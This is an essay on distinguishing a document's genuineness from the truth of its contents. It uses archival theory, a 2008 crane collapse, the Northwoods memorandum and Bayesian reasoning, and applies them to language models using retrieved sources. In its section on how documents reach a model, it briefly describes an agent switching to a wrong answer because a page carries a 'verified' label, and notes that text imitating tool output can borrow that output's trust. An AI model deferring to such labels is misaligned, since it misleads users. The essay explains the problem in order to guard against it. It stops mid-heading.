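# When AI systems treat a genuine document as proof of the event it describes

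## The difference between a genuine document and a true one

A genuine document was made by the person or office named on it, but its contents may still be false. Archivists, courts and intelligence analysts have their own methods for distinguishing genuineness from truth. The distinction is now also a practical problem for AI language models, which often answer questions using documents supplied by a search system. A model can treat the fact that a document is genuine, or that a public authority issued it, as proof of the event it describes. It can also make the opposite mistake and reject what a sound document does establish.

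Take an invented example, the crane report. A crane collapses on a quay, and the port authority publishes a report in which it writes that a contractor skipped an inspection before the collapse. The authority really did issue the report. A reader might draw six claims from it:

1. The port authority issued the report.
2. The report contains the statement that the contractor skipped an inspection.
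3. The contractor skipped the inspection.
4. The missed inspection caused the collapse.
5. The contractor is at fault.
6. The crane was in operation when it collapsed.

Authenticating the report means showing that the authority issued it, and a matching entry in the authority's own register would normally be enough. Establishing what the report contains takes only careful reading, but of the report itself rather than a summary, because a paraphrase easily turns "we found no record of an inspection" into the stronger claim that "no inspection took place".

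How far to trust the authority's claim that the contractor skipped the inspection depends on how the authority found out. Its staff may have gone through the contractor's logs and interviewed the crew, or they may have repeated what a rival firm told them. US courts limit the use of such claims as proof partly through the rule on hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. To establish the cause, engineers need to know which part failed and whether the inspection would have covered it. Fault depends on who had a duty to inspect, under which contract or regulation, and whether the contractor had an excuse. To find out what the crane was doing, an investigator would want the operator's log, witnesses or data from the controls.

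Cause, fault and operation are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A contractor who skips a required inspection is at fault for skipping it, even if the crane then collapses because a ship rams it. A missed inspection may also cause a collapse without any fault by the contractor, if the authority itself had closed the quay on the day the inspection was due. Neither cause nor fault shows whether the crane was lifting, idle or under repair, and even "in operation" is vague. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Construction Incidents Investigation Engineering Reports* describes a borderline case in which a crawler crane in lower Manhattan overturned with nothing on its hooks while the operator was trying to lower it in high wind.

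A downstream claim is one about cause, fault or operations that goes beyond the document's existence and wording. In the crane report, every claim from the skipped inspection onward is downstream, because whether a contractor inspected a crane is a fact about operations.

### A real collapse

On March 15, 2008, a tower crane fell in Manhattan and killed seven people. According to city records, an inspector had visited it on March 4, after a citizen complained that it looked poorly braced, and the Department of Buildings had closed the complaint with no violation. After the collapse, the inspector admitted he had never made the visit, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Arrests DOB Crane Inspector for Falsifying Inspection Route Sheet* (2008). The entry closing the complaint was a genuine official record, but it was based on an inspection that never happened.

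Even so, the missing inspection probably did not cause the collapse. The buildings commissioner, Patricia Lancaster, thought a visit on March 4 was unlikely to have prevented it because the equipment that failed was not yet on site, the Southeast Missourian reported. The engineering evidence in *Investigation of the March 15, 2008 Fatal Tower Crane Collapse*, Ayub's (2008) reconstruction for OSHA, supports her. Workers had hung an 11,200-pound steel collar from four polyester slings wrapped around the sharp-edged legs of the mast. In a laboratory, slings rigged that way failed at about 7,100 pounds under sustained load, compared with roughly 20,000 for a sound sling rigged properly. When the slings broke, the collar slid down the mast and tore away the supports below. Ayub did not determine which sling broke first, but found that one had been frayed before the job and that a proper inspection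 would have removed it from use. That inspection would have been separate from the March 4 visit in the city's records.

Official accounts also differed on what the crane was doing. Five days after the accident, Lancaster attributed it to an error during "jumping", the raising of a crane by adding sections to its mast. According to Ayub, the jump had ended about an hour before the collar fell, with no reported problems, and the crane was back in operation and holding a steel beam. The two accounts agree only if "jumping" includes tying the new sections to the building afterwards.

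Fault took years to resolve, and the outcome was different again. A court acquitted the rigging contractor of manslaughter in 2010, according to Cranes Today. NBC New York reported that the inspector's lawyer conceded at trial that his client had not inspected the crane, but the judge acquitted the inspector of every charge connected with the crane and convicted him over records from two other dates. The judge acquitted him partly because prosecutors had not shown that the relevant route sheet, the inspector's log of his visits, had been officially filed.

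Investigating bodies often say that they are not ruling on fault. OSHA warns that the findings in its engineering reports do not amount to a violation by any party named in them. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, US transport accident investigations are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. A reader who treats such a report as a verdict on the contractor is therefore misreading it.

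### Three kinds of authenticity

The archival scholar Luciana Duranti gave the standard account of why a properly made document can still be wrong. Her field, diplomatics, studies how documents come into being, what form they take and how they reach later readers. In *Diplomatics*, Duranti (1989) separates three kinds of authenticity that ordinary speech does not distinguish. A document has legal authenticity when a representative of a public authority has guaranteed it, during or after its creation. It has diplomatic authenticity when its author wrote it according to the practice of the time and place given in the text, and the person competent to create it signed it. It has historical authenticity when it attests to events that took place or to information that is true.

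Each can be present or absent whatever the state of the others, as Duranti's examples show.

| Document | Legally | Diplomatically | Historically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful private document in the customary form, without a public official's attestation | inauthentic | authentic | authentic |
| A papal brief that lacks the customary formula about the fisherman's ring | authentic | inauthentic | authentic |
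| A certificate that an office issued by the rules, with untrue information in it | authentic | authentic | false |
| A medieval charter that its owner rewrote after a fire, with a counterfeit seal but accurate terms | false | false | authentic |

Duranti's everyday example of a genuine but untrue document is a birth certificate that accidentally bears the wrong date of birth. The registry issued it in the correct form. Even if somebody later has the certificate annulled, it was legally genuine when the registry made it. The rewritten charter is the opposite case, a forgery whose contents are accurate, so exposing a forgery does not by itself refute its contents.

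Digital signatures have not changed this. A digital signature is a string of numbers that shows who sealed a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Duranti (1999), in *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*, classes it as a kind of seal. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, give a short proof of its limits. The proof compares two worlds with the same keys, signed statement and inputs to the program that checks the signature. The statement is true in one world and an honest mistake in the other. Because its inputs are the same, the program behaves the same way in both worlds, so it cannot be guaranteed to judge the statement correctly in both. The proof rules out only certainty, and a signature from a careful signer can still make a statement much more likely to be true.

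Diplomatics grew out of disputes over forged charters. In the ancient world a document counted as authentic because a temple, public office or archive kept it, and people eventually began depositing forgeries there. In the fifteenth century the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla proved that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant to the pope, was a forgery. In 1675 the Antwerp scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published general rules for testing old parchments, but he misapplied them to a diploma of the Frankish king Dagobert I and wrongly declared it forged, which discredited all Merovingian royal charters. The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon responded in 1681 with the treatise that founded the discipline, examining the ink, script, seals and formulas of about two hundred documents. These early critics wanted to know whether the contents were true, and Duranti notes that they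 tacitly assumed a genuine charter would also be truthful. This was reasonable for solemn royal and papal diplomas, because the offices that issued them were unlikely to put false information in that form. The assumption was no longer safe once scholars began studying archival documents of every kind.

### Authenticity and reliability

Archivists also distinguish between a record's authenticity and its reliability. Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* defines a record as authentic when it is the document it claims to be, and reliable when it can stand for the fact it is about. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how much control its makers exercised over the procedure that produced it. (Intelligence analysts use "reliability" to mean a source's track record, which they grade separately from the credibility of a particular report.) Authentication shows that nobody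 has tampered with a record since its creation, but it does not make the record more reliable than it was then. If anyone could have written an email in any form, a timestamp that a system adds later does not make the email a better guide to the facts.

Duranti also says a user needs to know that someone made the record under controlled conditions, as part of regular work and reasonably soon after the facts, and that this person was competent to make it and had a duty to get it right or a direct interest in doing so. These conditions are worth checking for the crane report. A report by an engineer who examined the inspection logs the following morning would be a far better basis for belief than one a press officer wrote from memory a year later, although both would be equally genuine.

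The operations logs of Canada's defence headquarters show that a real record can be unreliable. Duranti recounts that a public inquiry into the deployment of Canadian forces to Somalia asked for the logs in 1996 and found blank entries, missing serial numbers and duplicates. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out, because the logs had no standard operating procedures, their security was ineffective and staff tended to bypass the awkward system. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record of what had passed through the operations centre.

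Some archivists doubt that their profession can judge reliability at all. Kastenhofer, in *The logic of archival authenticity*, questions how an archivist would check whether a record is accurate, and points out that a record can be authentic or accurate without being both. She recalls professors at the University of Vienna who backdated oral examinations to fit the dates their computer system accepted. Such a record is inauthentic because it was not made on the date it gives, though the rest of it may be correct.

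An older glossary of the Society of American Archivists has a separate term, accuracy, for the truth of a record's contents, which can be established only by analyzing them. In practice, people usually infer accuracy from reliability and verify it only when reliability is very low. This shortcut is defensible, since Duranti accepts that a record that is both reliable and authentic can be presumed truthful, and courts and registries could not operate without that presumption. (She calls this truthfulness "genuineness", a word she used in her 1989 article to mean being what one purports to be.) But the presumption depends on knowing how the record came about, which a letterhead alone does not show.

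### The authenticity-as-proof error

The authenticity-as-proof error is accepting a further claim, such as that an event happened, because a document is genuine or official, without evidence for the steps in between. The fault is in the inference, so a person or a model can make this error and still reach a true conclusion. Suppose an authority's report says that a contractor skipped an inspection. A reader who believes this because the report carries the authority's seal makes the error, but a reader who believes it because the report describes the logs that the authority's engineers checked does not.

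The authenticity-as-proof error is different from being fooled by a forgery. A reader fooled by a forgery is wrong about who made the document, and authentication can correct that. Authentication doesn't help a reader who reads too much into a genuine report, and a successful check may even encourage the mistake. Language models also sometimes cite reports that nobody wrote, which a user can catch by looking for the report. In the authenticity-as-proof error, the user would find the report and see that the quotation is exact, but the conclusion would still lack support.

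The error is also distinct from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user says. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models the same wrong answer, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In three families of models, they could suppress much of the deference to the source by altering the model's internal activity, while affecting deference to the user far less. They could also do the reverse. Training a model to stop deferring to users may therefore leave its deference to sources largely intact. The prompts in this comparison contained only a one-line endorsement of the answer, so it tests the effect of the label more than how models read a report.

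Blanket scepticism is the opposite failure. A model that answers every question about the crane report by warning that official documents can be wrong discards good evidence, much as Papenbroeck did with the Merovingian charters.

### How documents reach a language model

A language model composes its answer from patterns it learned in training and from the prompt, the text it receives at the time. With retrieval, a search program looks through a collection or the web for passages that match the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The model receives only the words of these passages and cannot inspect the paper or call the port authority.

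Labels such as "verified" or "official" reach the model in the same string of text as the document. The label may come from the document's heading, a database field that the search program copies along with the passage, or a developer's instruction that describes the whole collection as trustworthy. It may mean that a member of staff checked where the file came from, or only that somebody typed the word on a web page. Kumar and Chopra describe an agent (a model that can use tools such as web search) that correctly states a museum's closing time. Its search tool, working as intended, then returns a page that lists a different time as "verified", and the agent changes its answer to the wrong time.

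*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "provenance". Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the text itself. Role-based provenance comes from the text's position in the conversation, such as the slot for tool output. Authenticated provenance is an origin that someone has established outside the text. A model that relies on the text alone cannot distinguish a trusted tool's output from identical text written by a user, so anyone who can write that text gains whatever extra weight the model gives the tool. A cryptographic tag can address this if separate software checks it with a key the writer does not have. Such a tag could confirm that the crane report came from the port authority, but how far to trust the report on whether the contractor skipped the inspection would still depend on what the authority's staff did to find out.

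## What each kind of document can settle

A reader who knows that a document is genuine still needs to ask what its author wrote it to do. The port authority's file on the crane might hold a contract that requires the contractor to inspect the crane, a log of past inspections, and a permit for work that nobody has started. All three could be genuine, but the contract proves that the contractor has a duty to inspect the crane, the log is evidence that inspections took place, and the permit shows only that the work is allowed.

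Archivists classify records in much the same way. InterPARES, a research project on electronic records that Duranti directed, separates retrospective records, which help people remember past actions, from prospective records, which guide future ones. Its glossary divides them further by function:

- A dispositive record brings an act into existence, because the writing itself is the act.
- A probative record is the written evidence that the law requires of an act that was complete before anyone wrote it down.
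- A supporting record is evidence of an activity that matters legally but does not result in a legal act.
- A narrative record is evidence of an activity with no legal relevance.
- An instructive record contains instructions for carrying out an action.

A sixth category, enabling records, mostly covers software. These categories are based on legal effect, so they are only a rough guide to a document's value as evidence. Duranti's *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records* lists most e-mails and reports as narrative, which puts a passer-by's angry e-mail in the same group as an engineer's report on months of testing. Five kinds are more useful for weighing evidence: documents that perform an act, records of an activity, plans and permissions, allegations that an office received, and investigators' findings. One document can contain several of these, so the reader has to classify each statement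 separately.

### Documents that perform an act

Suppose a university sends a woman a letter appointing her as an assistant professor. If the letter is genuine and valid, the university has appointed her, and there is no separate appointment that the letter could have misreported. The same is true of a contract or a court's verdict. Blanket scepticism is least justified for documents like these. A model that answers the question "Did the university appoint her?" with a warning that official documents can contain errors has misunderstood what kind of document the letter is.

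Validity does need checking, and it depends on the legal system. The first requirement is what Duranti calls competence, the authority and capacity to perform the act. She reproduces a 1987 appointment letter from the University of British Columbia that refers to an authorization by the Board of Governors, so in a dispute somebody could look for that authorization. Some acts also require delivery. An offer to buy a house takes effect only when it reaches the other party, so a genuine, signed offer left in a drawer has no effect yet. A will needs no such communication. Similarly, when a committee drafts guidelines for an association, the draft proves what the committee proposed, but only the version the association issues commits the association.

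People sign documents for different reasons. Duranti explains that a countersigning clerk takes responsibility for the document's form, such as the date, the address and the mention of taxes paid, but not for its content. A witness may vouch only that the signature is the author's. So a page with four official signatures may have only one signatory who takes responsibility for its content.

Probative records leave slightly more room for error, because someone writes them after the act. A marriage certificate is usually probative, since the ceremony makes the marriage and the registrar can still enter the wrong date.

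Even a valid act settles less about history than about law. Duranti illustrates this with Charles II of England, who said that his words were his own but his actions were his ministers'. Legally, everything his ministers did in his name was his act, even if he opposed it or knew nothing about it. Similarly, letters patent issued in George III's name in Lower Canada prove that the king made the grant, but they give a misleading picture of who chose the colony's officials. In practice, the Executive Council chose them. Duranti ranks neither legal nor historical truth above the other, but warns against inferring one directly from the other.

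A guilty verdict, likewise, settles that a court convicted the defendant. If the trial was proper, the verdict is also a good reason to think the defendant did it, but that conclusion rests on the evidence at trial. In the crane case, a valid inspection contract would largely settle who had a duty to inspect, but it would be no evidence that anyone climbed the mast.

### Records of an activity

Logs, receipts and timesheets are by-products of work. If a log is genuine, the people who kept it made the entry. How far the entry is evidence of the fact it records depends on the controls on how they kept the log. A reader should work out what that fact is before checking the controls.

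The operations logs that Canada's Somalia inquiry found unreliable were, according to Duranti, records of the messages that reached defence headquarters from Canadian forces abroad. Even a flawless log would have proved only that a message arrived at a certain time. If the message described a patrol, proving that the patrol took place would still have required evidence from the field. She makes a similar point about e-mail headers, which also record transmission and which she compares to the line a fax machine prints at the top of a page.

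Dates can mislead in the same way. An electronic record may carry the date its author gave it and the dates it was sent, filed and later retrieved. If a crane fell on Thursday, an inspection entry dated Monday but filed on Friday deserves closer scrutiny than one filed on Monday.

A record is usually most reliable about the matter it exists to control. Universities keep registration records to enrol students and to prove enrolment later, but Duranti notes that electronic registration systems also collect data for other purposes, such as long-term planning. A student whose enrolment is missing will probably complain within weeks, whereas an error in the planning data may remain for years. A receipt is good evidence for a related reason, since the payer and the payee have different interests and each has a motive to object to a wrong figure.

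A gap in a record can also be evidence if the keeper would normally have made an entry. If the contractor numbers every inspection and no number is missing, the lack of an entry for the week of the collapse suggests that no inspection took place. The same gap suggests very little if the crew fills in the log only when somebody remembers. Either way, the next step is to look for evidence that the log-keeper did not control, such as gate records or the crane operator's memory.

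### Plans, orders and permits

On March 13, 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a list of ways to manufacture a reason for invading Cuba. The project's code name was Northwoods. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962) suggested blowing up an American ship in Guantanamo Bay and blaming Cuba, staging a "Communist Cuban terror campaign" in Florida, and sinking a boatload of Cuban refugees, "real or simulated". It also proposed replacing a chartered airliner with an unmanned aircraft that would broadcast a distress call over Cuba and explode.

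The cover sheet to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Northwoods* (1962), the larger file on the project, lists them as the originator and places the papers in Box 29 of their central files for that year. The memorandum is therefore very good evidence that the country's most senior officers put forward these ideas and recommended sending them on. It would be a serious mistake to dismiss it as too outlandish to believe, or to cite it as proof that the United States had attacked its own citizens.

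The memorandum's wording shows that planning was at an early stage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the list "a preliminary submission suitable for planning purposes". They expected other agencies to submit ideas too, and a single plan to be developed from these submissions, with each project considered separately. They asked for the secretary's approval and recommended keeping the paper from the commanders of the unified and specified commands, who direct American forces in the field. Duranti's slides divide an administrative procedure into initiative, inquiry, consultation, deliberation, control of the deliberation, and execution. The memorandum answered another official's request for views, so it belongs to the consultation stage, and the decision and execution would have had to come later.

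A short extract can hide all this. Most of the proposals use "could", but in one of them four or five F-101 fighters "will be dispatched" from a Florida air base. On its own, that sentence reads like an order. If a search system retrieved only the paragraph about the fighters, a model would have no sign that the paragraph came from a list of suggestions.

Other records are needed to establish whether anyone carried out the proposals. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Operation Northwoods* concludes from circumstantial evidence that McNamara rejected them, since later records show no further work on pretexts. Three days after the memorandum, Lemnitzer mentioned "plans for creating plausible pretexts to use force" at a White House meeting. According to a memo of the meeting by Edward Lansdale, who ran the covert campaign against Cuba, President Kennedy replied bluntly that they were not discussing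 the use of US military force.

This argument relies partly on a lack of records, and the files are incomplete. The foundation notes that only one copy of the Northwoods papers has turned up, though several must once have existed, and the archive released the file with deletions. But the Joint Chiefs designed most of these incidents to be noticed. They wanted casualty lists in American newspapers, search ships finding wreckage, and finally an invasion. Such incidents would have left traces far beyond one box of papers, so the lack of traces is strong evidence that they did not happen. It is weaker evidence for the smallest items on the list, such as starting rumours over clandestine radio, which could have happened without leaving much trace.

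Records of the wider campaign, Operation Mongoose, include evidence of what was actually carried out. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US records, describes a CIA team that landed in western Cuba on March 12, the day before Lemnitzer sent the memorandum, and went on to build a network of almost 100 agents. Much of the rest of the campaign was never carried out. In February 1962 Lansdale had drawn up a timetable that ended in open revolt by October, but a historian who relied on it alone would be badly wrong about that summer. According to Lansdale's own review in July, 19 missions by sea had aborted, the CIA had delivered supplies once, and the sabotage that had taken place was done by Cuban exiles acting without the agency.

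Approval did not guarantee action either. Kennedy approved an expanded programme in August, with five submarine missions a month, but in October his brother Robert was still passing on the president's worry about meagre results. An order to stop is not proof that an operation stopped, either. Officials had postponed a raid on the Matahambre copper mine, but it went ahead during the missile crisis because of missed signals and the pressure for results.

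Plans often also make claims about the present, which need to be checked separately. The Joint Chiefs wrote that they knew Fidel Castro was backing subversion in Haiti, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Nicaragua. The genuine memorandum shows that they told their superior this, but judging whether it was true requires examining the intelligence behind it.

A valid permit grants permission and a valid order gives an instruction, so each is conclusive proof of that act. To establish what happened afterwards, a reader needs completion reports, payment records, witnesses or physical traces of the work.

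### Allegations that an office received

When someone sends a complaint to a public office, a clerk typically stamps it, numbers it and enters it in a register. The stamp and number show that the office received the complaint, and when. The office can register a complaint without anyone checking whether it is true.

The complaint still becomes part of the official record. Duranti explains that archivists call a document public if a public office created or received it. She also discusses tax returns, census forms and complaints of a crime, which combine private and public purposes, and she counts a document as public if a private person writes it by official command and in an official form. A claim made "according to government records" may therefore rest only on what a taxpayer wrote on a form.

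The federal reconstruction of the 2008 Manhattan crane collapse traced it to the slings. Someone who read the citizen's earlier complaint about poor bracing alongside a report of the collapse could easily conclude that bad bracing brought the crane down, and a language model summarizing the two could make the same mistake. The complainant may have been right about the bracing, but a correct warning followed by an accident does not establish the cause.

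Complaints from twenty people who independently noticed the same loose brace are far more convincing than a complaint from one. But complaints also increase after a newspaper story, and twenty neighbours may all be repeating one rumour. Complaints alone cannot show whether a type of crane is unusually dangerous, because an investigator would also need to know how many are in use and how often other types fail.

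Honest witnesses can also be wrong, and one of the Northwoods proposals depended on this. A pilot flying at the back of a group of fighters would radio that Cuban jets had attacked him, then leave the group and land in secret, while a boat scattered aircraft parts on the sea. The other pilots would return with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff called "a true story as far as they knew". Their signed statements would have been genuine and sincere but false about the attack.

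A criminal charge goes a step beyond an allegation because a prosecutor has adopted it. A genuine charging document proves that the accusation was made, and it usually starts a legal process, but it does not prove guilt. New York's case against the crane inspector ended in acquittal on the crane-related charges, so the arrest did not establish those crimes. The acquittal did not show that the inspection had taken place, and the inspector's own lawyer conceded that it had not.

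Police reports are harder to classify because they often mix several kinds of statement. An officer may write that the car was in the ditch when the police arrived, that a bystander saw it speeding, and that the driver was to blame. The position of the car is the officer's own observation, the speeding is the bystander's allegation, and the blame is the officer's conclusion. The officer signs the whole report, but the signature does not make the bystander's claim more reliable.

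### Investigators' findings

A finding is a conclusion reached by someone whose job was to investigate the matter and who weighed evidence, which makes it stronger than an allegation. A genuine report proves that the investigator or office reached that conclusion. Its value as evidence of cause or fault depends on how well the investigation was done. US courts can admit some official findings as evidence without having to accept them.

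A reader of the crane report can first check whether the port authority is stating its own finding or repeating someone else's claim. "The contractor told us that the brake had failed" is still an allegation, even in an official report. If the authority does state a finding, the reader can ask what its engineers examined and which other explanations they tested. The federal reconstruction of the Manhattan collapse meets this standard well because it draws on laboratory tests and leaves open the questions that the evidence did not resolve. The buildings commissioner's early explanation was not based on any such investigation.

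A finding about what caused an event does not settle whether anyone was at fault. To determine fault, the reader needs the contract or regulation that created the duty, and then the decision of a court or other body with authority to rule on fault.

A finding that comes with its evidence may well be the best account of an accident that anyone will ever produce. Critics shouldn't dismiss a particular report just because investigators sometimes make mistakes. They should be able to point to a specific problem, such as an omitted test, a conflict of interest or a second investigation with a different result.

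| Kind of document | What genuineness proves | Next evidence to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Performs an act (verdict, contract, appointment) | The act itself, if the document is also valid | The signer's authority and any required delivery; for the facts behind the act, the evidence its makers used |
| Record of an activity (log, receipt) | That the record-keeper made this entry | How and when the keeper made it, and a trace the keeper did not control |
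| Plan, order or permit | That someone proposed, ordered or allowed something | Approval of a plan, then reports, payments, witnesses or physical traces of execution |
| Allegation that an office received (complaint, witness statement) | That a person made the claim and the office received it | How the person knew, independent witnesses, and tests of other possible causes |
| Investigator's finding | That the investigator reached this conclusion | The underlying data and methods, other investigations and, for fault, the source of the duty and any ruling |

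## How far a genuine document should change a belief

If the port authority finds that the contractor was at fault for the crane collapse, a reader should become more confident that it was. How much more depends on how often the authority would blame a contractor who had done nothing wrong. The reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate the change.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, a reader updates a belief by one multiplication:

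new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

### The crane report in numbers

Suppose a reader initially gives a 30% chance that the contractor is at fault. Suppose too that the authority blames the contractor in 80% of cases where the contractor is at fault and in 40% of cases where it is not. These figures are invented, like the report itself. The calculation has four steps:

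1. The old odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43.
2. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 40%, which is 2.
3. The new odds are 0.43 × 2, or about 0.86.
4. Odds of 0.86 correspond to a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, or about 46%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 similar collapses, the contractor would be at fault in 300, and the authority would blame it in 240 of those. The authority would also wrongly blame the contractor in 280 of the other 700. It would therefore be right in 240 of the 520 cases where it blamed the contractor, or 46%.

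So even with a genuine official finding against it, the contractor is slightly more likely than not to be blameless. But the report is still informative, because it raised the belief that the contractor was at fault by 16 points. If the authority's report had not blamed the contractor, it would have been stronger evidence in the other direction. Its likelihood ratio would have been 20% divided by 60%, or one third, and the belief would have fallen to 12.5%.

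All this assumes that the authority issued the report. Suppose instead that only 90% of documents arriving by this route are genuine, and that a forger would blame the contractor half the time, whether or not it was at fault. If the contractor is at fault, the chance of receiving a document that blames it is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%. If it is not, the chance is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50%, or 41%. The ratio drops from 2 to about 1.88, and the belief that the contractor is at fault is about 45%. Certifying the document as genuine would raise it to 46%, a gain of less than two points.

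The gain is small because authentication removes only one source of doubt, the possibility that the document is a forgery. Checking the seal or signature doesn't change the fact that the authority blames 40% of the contractors who are not at fault. If the reader learned that it wrongly blamed only 20% of them, the belief after authentication would be 63%. In this case, finding out how the authority investigated is far more useful than proving that it wrote the report.

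### When authentication matters a great deal

Authenticating a document should change a belief more when forgeries are common, and more still when the issuer is accurate. The table assumes the same forger and the same 30% starting belief.

| How often the authority blames a contractor at fault / not at fault | Share of documents that are genuine | Belief before authentication | Belief after authentication | Gain in points |
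|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 90% | 45% | 46% | under 2 |
| 80% / 40% | 50% | 38% | 46% | 8 |
| 95% / 5% | 90% | 80% | 89% | 9 |
| 95% / 5% | 50% | 53% | 89% | 36 |

The effect of authentication also depends on the forger's motives. If the forger were a rival firm that always blamed the contractor, the belief in the last row would start at 44% instead of 53%, so authentication would add 45 points. But if the authority blamed the contractor equally often whatever the truth, the belief would stay at 30%, and proving that the authority wrote the report would add nothing.

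A document's likelihood ratio depends on the claim being tested. The crane report has a ratio of 2 for the claim that the contractor is at fault, but an enormous one for the claim that the authority blamed the contractor, because a genuine report containing that finding could hardly exist unless the authority had done so. A valid letter of appointment is similarly strong evidence that a university appointed someone. For claims like these, a reader mostly needs to authenticate the document, and should be close to certain after doing so.

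Language models do not reliably give evidence its proper weight. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of coin tosses and measured how much new tosses changed the models' estimates. Depending on the model, a summary of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 9 to 151 tosses. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

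### Copied and independent reports

Suppose a transport ministry now publishes a second report that also blames the contractor. If the ministry copied the authority's conclusion, it would have done so whether or not the contractor was at fault. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief stays at 46%. If the ministry's engineers investigated the event themselves, and were as accurate as the authority's, the second ratio would also be 2. The odds would double again, and the belief would rise to about 63%.

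The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved in *Experts* (2001) that, in general, the ratio for two agreeing sources is the first source's ratio multiplied by another fraction. That fraction is the chance that the second source agrees with the first when the claim is true, divided by the chance that it agrees when the claim is false. A blind follower always agrees, so both chances are 100% and the fraction is 1. The second report can add nothing even when the copying isn't automatic. If the ministry repeats 40% of the authority's findings and is no more likely to repeat the correct ones, the fraction is 40% over 40%, which is also 1.

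Many second reports fall between these cases. A ministry might read the authority's report critically and endorse 90% of the findings that are right but only 60% of those that are wrong. Its agreement would have a ratio of 1.5 and would raise the belief from 46% to 56%. Goldman counts this as partial independence, because the ministry could have caught a mistake that the authority missed.

Two offices' reports can also lack independence even if the offices were never in contact. If both took their account from the same rival firm, they would repeat any mistake in it. A reader therefore has to trace each report back to its evidence, since different letterheads and wording are only weak evidence of independence.

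David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copied report can be informative, for example, when the copier is selective. If the ministry reprints findings only from bodies that have usually been right, a reader who knows nothing about the port authority can infer from the reprint that the authority is probably accurate. A reader who already knows the authority's error rates learns nothing more from the ministry's choice. Twenty websites that reprint every official report provide no such evidence, because they don't select what they reprint.

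### Why readers defer to official sources

Nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for everything they read. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady observed that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and take such things on others' word. In *Testimony*, a review of Coady's book of the same name, Caraway (1994) explains that David Hume had argued that people trust testimony because humanity has generally found it to match the facts. Coady thought this argument was circular because it covertly relies on the trust in others that it is supposed to justify. He concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, alongside perception and memory.

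Reductionists disagree, and hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker. Jennifer Lackey takes a position between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she requires the hearer to have some evidence and both parties to be reliable, the speaker in making claims and the hearer in judging them. The dispute has limited practical importance for a reader of the crane report, because even someone who starts by trusting the authority should revise that trust after learning how it investigated.

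There are good reasons to start with some trust in an official source. It may have a long record that others can check. Goldman points out that a layperson who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction came true. In the same way, a reader can compare the port authority's past findings with later laboratory tests or court rulings. The comparison has to include contractors who turned out not to be at fault, since a list of correct accusations says nothing about how often the authority makes false ones. (Intelligence analysts grade such records with a scale called the Admiralty Code.)

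Officials also often have powers that outsiders lack, such as entering a site, seizing logs and questioning the crew. An office can combine evidence that no single employee has seen in full. The encyclopedia describes a UN commission's population report whose authors had divided up the work, so none of them had grounds for some of its combined claims until the report came out. The report could still be good evidence if the commission's methods were sound.

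Penalties for error give officials another reason to be careful, but only if errors are likely to be discovered. New York's crane inspector admitted only after the crane fell that he had not made the March 4 visit.

### Should an official finding replace the reader's own judgment?

Some philosophers go further and argue that an authority's word should replace a person's other reasons for belief. The main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). Suppose an authority is right more often than I am, and I give its opinion extra weight but sometimes overrule it. When I overrule it, I rely on my own, poorer judgment, so I would do better to follow the authority every time. Lackey reports a comparison with guessing which of two lights will flash when green comes up 75% of the time. People who guess green 75% of the time will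 be right in only 62.5% of cases, whereas rats, which always choose green, are right in 75%.

Raz assumes that the authority is more accurate than the reader and that no other relevant information is available. With the original crane figures, the first assumption fails. The authority gets 80% of the at-fault cases right and 60% of the others, or 66% overall. A reader who knew only that contractors are at fault in 30% of collapses could always answer "not at fault" and be right 70% of the time, so deferring completely to this authority would make the reader less accurate. The more accurate authority in the table is right 95% of the time, so deferring to it would be a large improvement.

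Other evidence should still count, even when the authority behind a report is accurate. Suppose the report has raised the belief that the contractor was at fault to 89%, and then a video is found that is ten times as likely to exist if the contractor was not at fault than if it was. If the video bears on the question independently of the report, the belief should fall to about 45%, whereas a reader who had let the report replace every other reason would stay at 89%.

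Lackey supports this objection with a harsher example. Suppose a churchgoer treats a pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor declares that women are morally inferior to men. Complete deference would make it rational to believe him despite overwhelming evidence to the contrary. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose opinions a person weighs with everything else. Hexsel defends a narrower form of deference that permits rational disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Lackey's view fits Bayes' rule better, because the rule gives a very accurate source a very large likelihood ratio without discarding any other evidence.

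### When to trust an official source less

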